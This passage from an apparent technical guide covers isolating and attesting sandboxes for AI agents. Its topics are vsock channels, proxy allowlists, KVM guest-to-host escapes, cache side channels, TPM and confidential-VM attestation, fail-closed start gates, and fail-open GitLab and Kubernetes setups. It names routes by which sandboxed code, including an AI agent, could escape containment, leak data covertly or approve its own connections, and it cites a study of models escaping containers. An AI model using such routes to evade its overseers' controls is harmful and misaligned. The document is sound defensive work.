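Tools run by a model provider, such as web search, bypass the virtual machine and its network rules, so they don't appear in any list of its devices or sockets. The operator has to look for them in the requests to the model, where they are named. METR offers an optional restriction in Middleman, the server that Hawk's model requests pass through. For runs at the strict level that use restricted credentials, Middleman rejects requests that use the provider's web search or web fetch tools, or that give the provider's code execution network access. It also rejects images and files referenced by URL, because the provider would have to fetch them, but accepts those included in the request. In line with the unrecognised-device rule, it also rejects any content type it does not recognise.

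The restriction applies to a whole set of evaluations, because all the tasks in it share one access token. Marking a single task as strict doesn't apply the restriction to that task, and Hawk warns the operator when the run starts. A run that uses a person's own credentials has no restriction at any level. The inventory should therefore record both the credentials the run uses and the tools it requests.

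Docker's agents can also call tools on the host through a gateway that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools. Docker advises users to treat tool servers on the host as a trusted part of the host. The approved list should include the gateway and every tool behind it.

### Tracekit Box and its three ports

Tracekit Box is a useful test of the inventory rule because its approved list is short. It runs each agent job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card, and a program on the host, the daemon, serves three vsock ports:

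| Port | Who connects | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 | The host | Commands and their output, files, the workspace's changes, and the order to shut down |
| 1025 | The guest | Web requests to a proxy on the host |
| 1026 | The guest | Start-up settings, such as environment variables, the proxy's address, resource limits and the host's time |

The host controls the guest through port 1024, so the main danger is in the guest's replies. Ghosh assumes the guest's agent program is hostile. The daemon limits each message to 1 MiB, parses it strictly, and checks any file path in it. Port 1026 serves the settings once and then closes.

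The guest can reach the outside only through the proxy on port 1025. The proxy refuses private addresses and cloud metadata services. It holds a request for an unlisted destination for up to two minutes while a person on the host decides whether to allow it. The proxy doesn't look up the destination's name until both that person and a separate approval program have agreed, because the lookup could leak data. The guest has no other way to look up names.

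Under Firecracker's naming scheme, a checker on the host should find listening sockets with filenames ending in `_1025` and `_1026` when the machine starts. Nothing should be listening on `_1026` after the guest has read its settings. Port 1024 needs no such file because the host opens that connection through Firecracker's main vsock socket. The check should fail if it finds an unrecognised file, such as one ending in `_1027`.

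A full inventory of the channels between guest and host would include more than the ports, which Ghosh calls the only ones. Each machine also has three disks, and the daemon keeps a console log, which presumably contains whatever the guest writes to its serial console. The disks and the log are probably harmless if the host treats their contents as untrusted, but they still belong on the approved list.

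Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks passed on 26 October 2026, on a real virtual machine host rented through GitHub. One check confirmed that the guest could not reach an unlisted website, and another confirmed that the proxy refused the metadata address. The check that the guest had no network card read a file inside the guest that lists its network interfaces. A query to Firecracker from the host would be better evidence. None of the 13 checks lists the open vsock ports.

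Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to find mistakes. The 15 fuzz targets covered the code that reads data from the guest or from outside servers. They produced nine findings, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh has fixed them all. In the most serious case, a guest could send an approved server a request that named a different website as its destination. The proxy would have added the real credential and passed the request on. If the server forwarded requests based on the named destination, it could have sent the credential to the other site. An inventory would not have revealed this flaw, because the request used an approved port.

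The developer ran all these tests, and each end-to-end check covers only one representative case. Nobody has yet reported putting a capable agent in the sandbox and telling it to escape. Ghosh also says that the first version does not use Firecracker's jailer, a companion program that confines the VMM to its own folder and limits what it can see and use on the host. Firecracker runs as the same user as the daemon, with only its standard system-call filter. The daemon accepts commands from any process run by that user, so code that broke out of the virtual machine might be able to approve its own connections.

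On rented cloud servers, the proxy can also fail to block the host's public address. It finds the addresses to block by reading the host's network interfaces, but a cloud server's public address often does not appear there. If the operator's rules allow that address, the guest can use the proxy to reach services on the host. To prevent this, the operator has to block the address by hand with `--egress-block`.

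### What an inventory cannot exclude

Approved devices can contain flaws that let a guest run code on the host. In June 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published ITScape, which exploits a timing error in the emulated interrupt controller, the component that signals the guest's processor when a device needs attention. According to The Hacker News (2026), ITScape was the first publicly demonstrated guest-to-host escape on Arm processors under KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Ordinary guests need an interrupt controller, so any sensible list of approved devices would include one.

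Kim disclosed two more KVM flaws that summer, both affecting Intel and AMD machines that allow nested virtualisation, where a guest runs virtual machines of its own. The exploit published with the first flaw, Januscape, crashes the host from inside a guest, according to Arnold (2026) in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* warns that an attacker might also be able to run code on the host. The second flaw, Zapscape, followed in August. The Hacker News reports that its exploit can run commands on the host with full administrator rights.

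Most sandboxes don't need nested virtualisation, so the operator can turn it off and have the checker confirm the setting. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40026*, the files `/sys/module/kvm_intel/parameters/nested` and its counterpart under `kvm_amd` should contain `N`. A checker can also compare the kernel and VMM versions with published security notices, though this can't detect undisclosed flaws. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models' successful escapes from containers in its tests relied on known misconfigurations or disclosed flaws.

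Removing a device still helps, because the guest can no longer reach that device's code to attack it. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* cites CVE-2019-18960, a memory error in Firecracker's vsock device. A guest without vsock would not have been exposed to it.

Timing side channels need no device. Two guests on the same processor may share its cache, a small store of recently used data. If one guest fills part of the cache, the other's data there takes slightly longer to read, and the second guest can measure the delay. Two cooperating programs can send bits this way, with a delay for 1 and no delay for 0. The Meltdown attack of 2018 used the cache to extract data that a program had no permission to read. The VMM and the host's kernel have no connection to list, because the guests communicate only by using the processor.

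Firecracker's designers considered such attacks a threat, but *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* notes that they offered no special countermeasures beyond recommended settings for the host and guest kernels. An operator who does not trust the guest can rely only on the host's settings. Linux lists its protections against known processor flaws in `/sys/devices/system/cpu/vulnerabilities/`, and the checker can also confirm that the host has turned off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a processor core at once. A sensitive workload running on its own physical machine has no neighbouring guests that could receive its signals, but it still shares a processor with the host.

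## What attestation can prove, and to whom

All the checks so far require running commands on the host, which an AI laboratory that hires an outside testing company usually cannot do. The laboratory can ask the tester for the device list and the firewall rules, but it cannot tell whether they describe the machine that will run its model or whether they have been edited. With attestation, a protected component of the tester's machine signs a description of the machine's state, and the laboratory checks the signature and the description remotely.

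*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in this exchange. The attester is the machine being checked, and it produces signed evidence about its state. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which describe an acceptable machine. The relying party acts on the verifier's result. Here the tester's host is the attester and the laboratory is the relying party, which gives the tester access to its model only if the result is good.

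The laboratory can act as its own verifier, but a tester that works for competing laboratories may not want any of them to see its full configuration. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that an attacker can use evidence to identify machines that run weak firmware. An independent verifier could examine the evidence and pass on only the result, though the laboratory would then have to trust the verifier too.

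The verifier can send its result straight to the laboratory that asked, or give it to the tester to show to several laboratories, like a passport. Reusing the result saves work, but it describes the machine as it was when the verifier checked it. Either way, the laboratory assumes that the machine does not comply until a good result arrives, so it withholds its model if the verifier is unreachable.

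The Irregular incidents did not require attestation, because Anthropic might have found the open route by comparing an unsigned copy of Irregular's settings with its own plan. Attestation's signature matters when an intruder may have altered the tester's host, or when the laboratory has to convince someone who trusts neither company, such as a regulator.

### Measured boot

Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can sign messages with keys it never releases. It also has registers that software cannot write to directly. When the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before running it and asks the TPM to add the hash, or measurement, to a register. The TPM combines the measurement with the register's current value:

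new = H(old ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. A TPM emulator in Chromium's source code uses SHA-1 for H. *RFC 9683* recommends newer TPMs that can use SHA-256, because attackers can construct different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash.

To illustrate, let H(old ‖ measurement) be a toy hash function that returns the remainder from dividing 100 × old + measurement by 97, and let the register start at 0. The two machines below differ in one line of a settings file, which disables IPv6 forwarding on one machine and enables it on the other.

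| Component, in order | Measurement, forwarding off | Register | Measurement, forwarding on | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Host kernel | 17 | 43 | 17 | 43 |
| Network settings | 63 | 95 | 20 | 52 |
| VMM | 08 | 2 | 08 | 67 |

With forwarding off, the third row is 100 × 43 + 63 = 4,363, which leaves a remainder of 95. The VMM is identical on both machines, but the final values differ because each step starts from the previous result. The final value also depends on the order of measurement, so if the machine with forwarding off measured its settings before its kernel, it would finish on 84.

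Malicious software on the other machine could hide the change by adding an invented measurement of 92, which brings the toy register back to 2. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that software cannot remove a measurement from a register because the hash works in only one direction.

The verifier then obtains the registers in five steps:

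1. The verifier sends the host a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce. This signed message is a quote.
3. The host returns the quote and an event log, which lists every measurement in order.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and recalculates the registers from the log.
5. The verifier compares the log's entries with its reference values.

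Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting the machine if any of these comparisons fails or if the answer takes longer than the verifier allows. The nonce stops the host from replaying a quote from when its settings were correct. The log doesn't need its own signature because a false entry would produce a register value that doesn't match the one in the quote.

Software on the host cannot forge a quote either. TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification for these chips, requires every attestation message to begin with a fixed marker. The TPM signs these messages with restricted keys, which it will not use to sign outside data that begins with the same marker.

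A quote covers only what some program measured. By convention, even-numbered registers are for code and odd-numbered ones are for the matching configuration, so a start-up setting can appear in a quote. But if an administrator later changes a firewall rule and no program measures the change, the quote won't reflect it. Fedorkow and colleagues wrote their procedure for routers and similar equipment, and left out virtual machines and continuous measurement of a running system. They note that on a host with virtual machines, the hypervisor has to continue the chain of measurements.

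### What SEV-SNP and TDX report

Processor makers also offer attestation for individual virtual machines. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX can run a guest as a confidential virtual machine, whose private memory the host's software cannot read or secretly alter. These features mainly serve customers who rent machines from a cloud company and do not want to trust its hosts. An isolation check has the opposite aim of protecting everything outside the virtual machine from the guest.

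SEV-SNP and TDX both take a launch measurement, which identifies the guest's initial contents. These include its firmware and, in some setups, its kernel and start-up options. Before an SEV-SNP guest starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip hashes the memory that the host loads into the guest, along with the address of each block. On Intel machines, a small trusted program called the TDX module does the equivalent. TDX also has four registers that software can extend while the guest runs.

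When the guest requests a signed report, it can add 64 bytes of its own data, normally a hash of data that includes the verifier's nonce. The verifier traces the signature back to a key that AMD or Intel vouches for. A valid report therefore shows that a genuine processor started a guest with the expected contents.

An attestation report does not show where the guest's packets go. It omits the host's routes and firewall rules, and by itself it does not list every device attached to the guest. If a tester starts two guests from the same image and connects one to a closed bridge and the other to the internet, their launch measurements will be identical. A laboratory could verify both reports and still not know which guest is online.

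When the host starts the guest, it can write a hash of its configuration into a field of the attestation report. The processor signs this field without checking that the hash matches the configuration, so the laboratory learns only what the host claimed. Confidential memory also prevents an earlier check, in which the host searches the guest's private memory for credentials.

A laboratory that wants evidence about the network has three main options. They differ in what happens if the guest or the host misbehaves:

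| Option | Hostile code controls the guest's kernel | An attacker controls the host's software |
|---|---|---|
| The host signs its live configuration | The host's restrictions still apply | The attacker can feed the checker false data |
| The guest has no network drivers | The code can bring its own driver | The guest still starts without drivers, but the host may offer it a network device |
| A second attested machine enforces the policy | The policy still applies | The policy still applies to ordinary traffic, but the host can help the guest leak data through side channels |

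### Signing the host's live configuration

One option is to extend measured boot to the checker. The host's firmware measures the kernel, and the kernel measures the checker before starting it. When a nonce arrives, the checker reads the VMM's devices, the routes, the firewall rules and the open sockets. It writes the results into a statement, adds the statement's hash to a TPM register and requests a quote. The laboratory can then verify both the statement and which checker produced it.

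Birkholz and colleagues call this kind of chain layered attestation, and they require each layer to measure the next before starting it. A layer must also be unable to change the measurements of itself. The guest has no part in the chain, which suits an operator who does not trust the guest.

If the guest's traffic passes through a proxy on another machine, the laboratory also needs evidence from that machine. RFC 9334 describes an arrangement in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other components and reports on how they fit together. Without this arrangement, the tester's host could truthfully report a single connection to a proxy that forwards everything.

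The main weakness is that the laboratory has to trust a lot of software. An attacker who takes over the host's kernel after start-up can give the checker a false list of devices without changing the earlier measurements. A tester can reduce this risk by running a small host system that allows no administrator logins and loads no new kernel code. The laboratory can recognise that system by its measurements.

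Arthur and Challener note that TPM register values can restrict the use of other objects, so the TPM can also make a signing key usable only while its registers hold approved values. A host that started altered software could not then sign a statement with that key. Ghosh's Tracekit Box keeps signed records out of the guest's reach, but its first version puts the signer on the same host and depends on the host's operator being trustworthy, so a distant laboratory would have to trust that operator too.

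### A guest without network drivers

The laboratory could instead supply a guest image whose kernel contains no network drivers and will not load new ones. If the launch measurement covers that kernel and its start-up options, a valid report shows that the guest started without the software to use a network card. Even if the tester connected the guest to the internet by mistake, an ordinary program in the guest would have no network access.

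The measurement also has to cover the rest of the system. If the kernel loads programs from an unmeasured disk, the tester could have changed them. The image's builder can put a hash of the disk's contents in the measured start-up options and have the kernel check each block against it.

Removing network drivers from the guest image works only if the untrusted workload cannot take over the kernel. An attacker with full control of the kernel can write a driver into memory and use any network card the host has attached. Since the whole guest is untrusted here, an image without network drivers is useful only as an extra safeguard against the tester's configuration errors. Other channels, such as vsock or a shared folder, also stay open unless the builder removes their drivers too.

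### Airlock's second machine

*Airlock*, a November 2026 paper by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, describes a system that keeps the network policy in a confidential virtual machine separate from the workload machine, where the agent runs. The agent's network and file requests go to the Airlock machine, which checks each one against the user's policy and makes any permitted connection itself. The real credentials stay in the Airlock machine, and the agent receives only placeholders.

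The design uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a counterpart to SEV-SNP and TDX. In CCA, a small piece of firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) controls the memory of each confidential machine and measures its initial contents. The researchers modified the RMM so that it can also control how two machines communicate:

1. The workload machine starts with a channel policy in its start-up options. The policy identifies the Airlock machine by its launch measurement and permits no other peer.
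2. The Airlock machine starts and receives a matching policy from the user.
3. Each machine gives its policy to the RMM, which checks that the two agree and that the named measurements are correct.
4. The RMM creates a block of memory that only these two machines can use. It removes any memory that the workload shares with the host and prevents it from sharing more.
5. The RMM adds the accepted policy to a register that appears in the Airlock machine's attestation token.

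Neither machine can change an installed policy. A verifier can learn from the token which software the Airlock machine started with, which workload it serves, that nobody else can use the shared memory, and that the workload cannot share memory with the host. An SEV-SNP or TDX launch measurement identifies only a guest's contents, while this token also covers its memory channels.

The laboratory also needs to know which websites the policy allows. The Airlock machine records each network and file policy, with its hash, in Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never alters old ones. It also logs connections and file operations there. The log begins with the attestation token, which contains hashes of the log-signing key's certificate and an identifier for the current start-up. If somebody copied the token into a forged log, the key or the identifier would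 not match.

A new HTTPS connection waits until the ledger has stored its record. File operations proceed immediately, and the Airlock machine sends their records every two seconds by default. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock machine, records already in the ledger survive, but unsent ones from the last few seconds may not. The machine also records a heartbeat every ten seconds so a verifier can distinguish an idle agent from a stopped log.

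*Airlock* assumes that an adversary controls the workload's kernel and that the host may be helping the adversary. Hostile code in the workload cannot open a connection to the Airlock machine, which only makes outgoing connections to the workload and treats everything it receives on them as untrusted. The laboratory still has to trust the processor, its firmware and all the software in the Airlock machine, including a Linux kernel. If hostile code in the workload exploits a flaw in that software and takes control of it, both the policy and the credentials are lost.

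Some channels also remain between the workload and the host. When the workload accesses an emulated device register, the processor passes control to the host, which responds. The two could collude by encoding data in the values or timing of these accesses. This matters to a laboratory that distrusts the tester, because the host probably has its own internet connection. The paper also excludes physical attacks and the misuse of services that the policy permits, so an attack like the one on Claude Cowork, which uploaded files through an approved service, could still succeed.

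The researchers measured Airlock's speed on 12 agent tasks, running each six times. Tasks took an average of 91.4 seconds, 7% longer than the 85.7 seconds they took with the agent and its supervisor in one confidential machine. Time spent on local processing rose by 33%, but the agents spent most of each task waiting for the AI model. Waiting for the ledger added about 259 milliseconds to each new HTTPS connection and brought the average task time to 95.0 seconds.

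Bulk transfers between the two machines slowed more, with throughput 51–70% lower than between two programs in one machine. File operations slowed by no more than 14%, except in a test that forced every small write onto the disk before continuing, where throughput fell by 35%.

The researchers had no commercial CCA processor, so they measured these figures on a development board that imitated CCA's separation in software. They expect real hardware to be faster. They also used an emulator to check that the system worked. They base their security argument on an analysis of the design, and report no attempts to break out of the prototype in their evaluation. Moving Airlock to TDX would require Intel's cooperation, and the researchers expect moving it to SEV-SNP to be harder still.

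### What an isolation statement must contain

A statement that contains only the word "isolated" is nearly useless to a laboratory, whichever component signs it. The invented example below gives the laboratory enough information to judge the isolation for itself. The signature covers every line, and the dots stand for the rest of a long number.

```
machine        job7, start-up 5e1c…, image 9a40…
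checker        version 12, hash 77d2…
configuration  hash c31b…, full text attached
results        attached devices     pass
               IPv4 and IPv6 paths  pass
               credential scan      pass
               channel inventory    pass
               outside probe        incomplete
nonce          81f6…
checked        14:02:07 to 14:02:31
expires        14:07:31
```

The laboratory should refuse this machine because the outside probe did not finish. Since the tester reported each result separately, the laboratory can apply its own rule for incomplete checks. With a single overall "pass", it would have had to trust the tester's rule. The laboratory should also refuse a statement that leaves out a check it requires.

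The machine's identity must include a random number for the particular start-up as well as the image's hash. Many guests can share an image, so with the hash alone a tester could check a closed guest and present its statement for an open one. For this reason, Birkholz and colleagues require evidence to be securely linked to the environment it describes. If the laboratory sends its model or a credential to the guest over an encrypted connection, the statement should also include a hash of the guest's public key, so that the laboratory can confirm that the connection ends in the machine the checker examined.

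The configuration hash lets the laboratory compare the machine with the written plan both companies agreed to. The checker has to write the settings in a fixed order and format before hashing them, because even an extra space would change the result. The hash should cover the devices and their settings, the host's routes and firewall rules, the approved channels, and any allowlist, including one on a separate proxy. If the hash differs from the expected one, the laboratory needs the full configuration text to find out why.

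The checker's version and hash identify the program that ran the tests. A "pass" from an old version that didn't test IPv6 is weaker evidence of isolation than one from a version that did. The statement could also include the results of the positive controls.

The laboratory's nonce proves that the signer signed the statement after receiving the nonce. The checks may be older, because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a machine may have collected its claims long before signing them. The checker should therefore wait for the nonce before it starts, and the statement should record when the checks began and ended.

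The expiry time limits how long the laboratory may rely on the statement. The laboratory should also use its own clock to measure the time between sending the nonce and receiving the answer, since the tester's clock could be wrong. With a limit of five minutes, it would reject an answer that took six, even if the statement's expiry time had not passed. A short lifetime reduces the time between the check and the use, but it cannot stop somebody from adding a network card a second after the signature, so the gate that starts the workload must handle later changes.

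### What a valid signature leaves open

Attestation identifies the software that started but does not show that the software is correct. If the approved checker ignores vsock, every genuine copy will too, and its signed statements will be consistently wrong. Similarly, Fedorkow and colleagues note that a verifier can confirm that a known package is running unmodified on network equipment, but the owner still has to decide whether it is the right package.

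Approved software can also be compromised after it starts, and *Airlock* states that attestation cannot prove that it hasn't been. If hostile code exploits a flaw in the VMM and takes control of the host, the start-up measurements still describe the original programs, so the laboratory may receive a valid quote from a host that no longer behaves as those programs should.

The reference values can also be wrong. Somebody has to calculate the hash of the approved system, and an insider who alters the software before then will get the altered version approved. A laboratory that can build the image from source code and get the same hash does not have to take the tester's word that the image matches the source.

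The laboratory also depends on whoever made and protects the signing key. An attacker who copies the key in the factory or extracts it from the chip can sign a false statement that looks genuine. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent such physical attacks.

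Physical access is a particular problem with an outside tester, because the machines are in the tester's building or in a data centre the tester chose. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that somebody could fit a stolen genuine TPM to a counterfeit device, which a verifier might be unable to tell from the real one. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier accept only specific machines in places it considers secure, instead of every machine from a trusted manufacturer. A laboratory that needs protection from the tester's staff would have to keep the machines on its own premises or with a company it trusts to guard them.

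## Holding the workload until the check passes

An isolation check offers no protection if the workload can start before the check passes. The gate, a program on the host, prevents this by creating the virtual machine, running the checks and starting the workload only if they pass. No other program should have permission to start the workload.

### The gate sequence

The gate works in this order:

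1. It scans the disk image for credentials. It then boots the test image on the workload's network interface, runs the probes and shuts the test image down.
2. It creates the workload's machine in a paused state.
3. It reads the machine's devices and the host's routes, firewall rules and open sockets.
4. It compares what it finds with the operator's written plan.
5. It records every result, along with a hash of the state it read.
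6. If every required check has passed, it releases the machine.
7. On any other outcome, it destroys the machine.

The probes run first because a paused guest cannot send packets. If the VMM cannot start a guest paused, the operator can boot the workload's machine from a trusted image and deliver the untrusted files and commands only after the checks pass. The probes can then run on the same machine that will run the workload, but the image must contain nothing that the workload's author supplied.

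QEMU's *Managed start up options* describes how to start a virtual machine paused. With the option `-S`, QEMU sets up the whole machine according to its start command but runs no guest code. The devices already exist at that point, so the checker can run `info network`, `info qtree` and its other queries. The monitor command `cont` then starts the guest. If QEMU is receiving the machine's state from elsewhere, the checker should wait until the transfer completes, because QEMU changes the paused machine at that point.

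QEMU's experimental `--preconfig` option also pauses QEMU, but before it creates the machine. That is too early for an isolation check, because there is no finished device list to read.

Operators who use libvirt can run `virsh start --paused`. According to IBM's *start*, a reference page for the command, this suspends the machine as soon as it starts. Red Hat's *Starting, Suspending, Resuming, Saving, and Restoring a Guest Virtual Machine* describes it as booting the machine and then pausing it, if the driver supports this. Under either description, the guest could run briefly before it is paused. The gate can rule this out by confirming that the QEMU process has `-S` among its arguments and that the machine is still paused.

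Two other `virsh start` options are useful to a gate. With `--autodestroy`, libvirt destroys the machine when the program that started it disconnects, so a crashed gate does not leave a machine behind. The gate has to keep one connection open throughout, because a single `virsh` command disconnects when it finishes, which would destroy the machine. With `--force-boot`, libvirt discards any saved memory and boots afresh. Without it, `virsh start` may restore an old session that nobody has checked.

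### Pseudocode that refuses by default

The code below covers steps 2 to 7. It treats the earlier probe and credential scan as checks whose results it looks up.

```
def start(plan):
    vm = None
    released = False
    try:
        vm = create_paused(plan)
        before = live_state(vm)
        for check in plan.required_checks:
            result = run(check, vm, plan, time_limit=30)
            record(vm, check, result, before)
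            if result != "pass":
                return "refused"
        if live_state(vm) != before:
            return "refused"
        release(vm)
        released = True
        return "started"
    except Exception:
        return "refused"
    finally:
        if vm is not None and not released:
            destroy(vm)
```

The condition `result != "pass"` makes the gate fail-closed. If it were `result == "fail"`, a check that returned "unknown" or "timeout" would let the workload start. The `except` line also blocks the start when a check raises an error, a time limit raises an exception, or a full disk prevents the gate from recording a result. If the connection to the VMM drops during `release`, the gate cannot tell whether the guest is running, so it destroys the machine.

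If `required_checks` is empty, this code passes every machine, so the gate should refuse a plan that omits any standard check. `live_state` has to raise an error when a query fails, because if it returned an empty answer, two failed queries would count as matching states. If the host kills the gate, the `finally` block never runs, which is why `--autodestroy` is worth having. If `destroy` fails, the gate should alert a person and keep trying.

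The operator should test the gate by causing each of these faults on purpose. If the operator removes a tool that a check needs, for example, the gate should block the workload. Without such tests, error-handling code often runs for the first time when a real fault occurs.

### GitLab's agent flows

Software that depends on a sandbox often starts without one. GitLab's sandbox for AI agents wraps each flow in Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime (SRT). This requires an image that contains SRT and a job that can create user and mount namespaces. If either was missing, GitLab by design ran the flow without the sandbox and put a warning in the job's log. Without the sandbox's network rules, the agent could connect to anything that the runner, the machine executing the job, could reach.

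When the sandbox cannot start, GitLab runs the flow without it. GitLab calls this a "graceful fallback", but also warns in its guide that a flow "can run fine and still be unprotected". An administrator who had written a careful allowlist would have seen the flow finish normally, with the only sign of trouble in a log that people have little reason to open after a successful job.

Version 19.6 added a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". If a group owner or instance administrator selects it, a job that cannot create the sandbox fails with an error message that it is refusing to run. The setting applies to every project in the group or instance, and projects cannot turn it off in their own configuration files. Groups that do not select it still have the old fallback. The sandbox itself had been generally available since version 18.8.

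GitLab says it cannot guarantee isolation with this setting for projects that use a custom image or a `setup_script`, which runs commands before the flow. The requirement checks for a command named `srt` inside the job, and these projects control which program has that name. Presumably, somebody could install a script called `srt` that starts the flow with no restrictions, and the requirement would accept it.

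The `setup_script` is also a problem, even if nobody tampers with `srt`. GitLab says the script's commands run outside the sandbox, before SRT applies, and can read all the flow's environment variables, including the login token of the user who triggered the flow. GitLab recommends that a security reviewer approve every change to the file containing the script.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar fault. It asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there, but it used to read the folder's settings first. An attacker could put a command in those settings, and it would run on the user's computer before the question appeared. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of vulnerabilities in which code ran before the user had consented. It fixed each one by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running anything from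 the folder. Likewise, a gate on a virtual machine must not run the project's build scripts or load the project's settings as code to prepare for the check.

### Kubernetes policies that do nothing or arrive late

GitLab advises customers to limit what an unsandboxed flow can reach by putting a firewall on the runner or using a Kubernetes network policy. Kubernetes runs containers on a cluster of machines, called nodes. It groups the containers into pods, and some clusters run each pod in its own microVM. A network policy lists the connections that certain pods may make. Such policies can also fail open.

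Kubernetes stores network policies but relies on a separate network plugin to enforce them. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* warns that a policy "will have no effect" without a component that implements it. An operator can therefore submit a policy that denies all traffic, see Kubernetes accept it, and still have pods with full internet access.

This can happen even on a cluster whose plugin supports policies. Amazon's plugin gained support in version 1.14, but AWS's *Amazon VPC CNI now supports Kubernetes NetworkPolicy enforcement* (2023) notes that the feature was off by default at launch. AWS's current instructions, *Restrict Pod network traffic with Kubernetes network policies*, still include a step to turn it on. The checker can count the containers in each of the plugin's own pods. According to the same instructions, pods on recent versions have two, and a pod with only one means that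 policy enforcement is off. If the operator manages the plugin themselves, the checker should also read `--enable-network-policy`, a separate switch on the second container.

Another possible failure is that a pod starts unprotected because the plugin is still processing a new policy. The Kubernetes API doesn't show when the plugin has finished, so creating the policy shortly before the pod is not enough. The gate has to query the plugin or read the rules on the node.

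Once a network plugin has processed a policy, Kubernetes requires the plugin to filter each new pod's traffic from the moment the pod starts. Amazon's plugin does not appear to meet this requirement in standard mode, its default. According to AWS, the plugin sets up a pod's policies while the pod is starting and allows all traffic until setup finishes. A program that sends data as soon as it starts could therefore do so before the filter is in place.

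| Plugin setting | Before the pod's policy is ready | If the policy is never ready |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, standard mode | All traffic allowed | All traffic stays allowed |
| Amazon, strict mode | Traffic denied by default | Traffic stays denied |
| Calico with a setup timeout | Containers wait | Containers start when the time runs out |

Amazon's strict mode closes the interval by starting each pod with a rule that denies all traffic. Operators turn it on by setting `NETWORK_POLICY_ENFORCING_MODE` to `strict`. They must then write policies for every destination in the cluster that a pod needs, and for the cluster's name servers. AWS re:Post's *troubleshooting kubernetes network policies enforcing policies in amazon eks* adds that operators must explicitly allow name lookups. The default denial does not cover pods that use the node's own network connection, so the gate should refuse any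 untrusted pod configured to use it.

Calico, another plugin, can hold a pod's containers until it has installed the policy. Tigera's *Configure the Calico CNI plugins* describes the setting for this, `policy_setup_timeout_seconds`, with an example of 10 seconds. The containers also start if the timeout expires first, so the setting protects against ordinary delays but not against a plugin that has stopped working. An isolation gate should instead refuse to start the workload when the timeout expires. Calico's `readiness_gates` setting comes closer, because it makes the plugin poll a list of web addresses and continue setting up a pod's network only when all are ready. An operator could put a health check for the policy software at one of those addresses.

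Kubernetes can also run an operator's program in an "init container" before a pod's main containers start. Kubernetes suggests using one to wait until a needed service is reachable. An isolation gate could instead wait until a forbidden listener becomes unreachable, since the policy applies to both init and main containers. The program would need a positive control. Because it would run inside the pod, it would supplement reading the rules on the node rather than replace it.

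Even when a network policy is in force, it leaves gaps that the gate must cover in other ways. Kubernetes guarantees that a deny-all policy blocks TCP, UDP and SCTP traffic, but whether it blocks ping packets depends on the network plugin. A pod can always exchange traffic with its own node, so the gate must also check the services there.

### What can change after the check

The check-to-use gap begins when the checker reads the machine's state. Any later change to that state can make a correct result wrong.

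With a paused QEMU machine, the gap exists before the guest has run. QEMU lists adding devices as a normal use of the paused state, so management software might attach a network card after the checker reads the device list but before the gate releases the machine. The second call to `live_state` in the pseudocode would catch this unless the card was attached in the last moment before the release.

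Firewall rules change when an administrator reloads them or a service restarts. Routine cleanup can also allow traffic that was previously blocked. On Amazon's VPC CNI plugin, deleting the policies that applied to a pod used to leave it with all traffic allowed, even in strict mode. According to AWS re:Post's *aws vpc cni network policy architecture and troubleshooting*, version 1.19.3 fixed this, and such pods now return to denying traffic. A check at the start of the run would have missed the problem on older versions, because the pod was closed until the policies were deleted.

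Restoring a snapshot can replace the machine that the gate examined. QEMU's `loadvm` command returns the whole virtual machine to an earlier state, according to QEMU. That state may contain credentials or hostile programs that the current disk does not. The restored machine may also start immediately, because saved images record whether the machine was running or paused, according to a libvirt developer's description of a code change. The change added a way to request a paused restore, which a gate needs. After a restore, the gate should repeat every check, as it would for a new machine.

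A reused machine keeps whatever the last task left on its disk, which for AI agents includes text as well as programs. Anthropic warns that hostile instructions in an agent's memory files or in a shared workspace load again each time the agent starts. It also notes that the provider of a remote tool can change the tool's behavior after the user has approved it. Rechecking the host's configuration would not detect this change, because nothing on the host is different.

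Most of the risk that somebody makes an unplanned change to the host comes after the machine is released. As an invented example, suppose that such changes happen at random, once every 1,000 hours on average, that the gate takes 24 seconds from reading the state to releasing the machine, and that the workload runs for eight hours. The chance of a change within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/1000), which is about 0.0007% for the 24 seconds and 0.8% for the run. A faster gate would hardly reduce the total, so the operator also needs to control changes while the workload runs.

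### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does about a change | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Locked configuration | Prevents it | Changes by whoever holds the remaining permissions |
| Repeated checks | Finds it at the next check | Leaks between checks |
| Expiring approvals | Limits how old a check can be at the start | Changes before the approval expires or after the start |
| Automatic shutdown | Stops the machine soon after the change | Leaks before the shutdown, and changes the host does not report |

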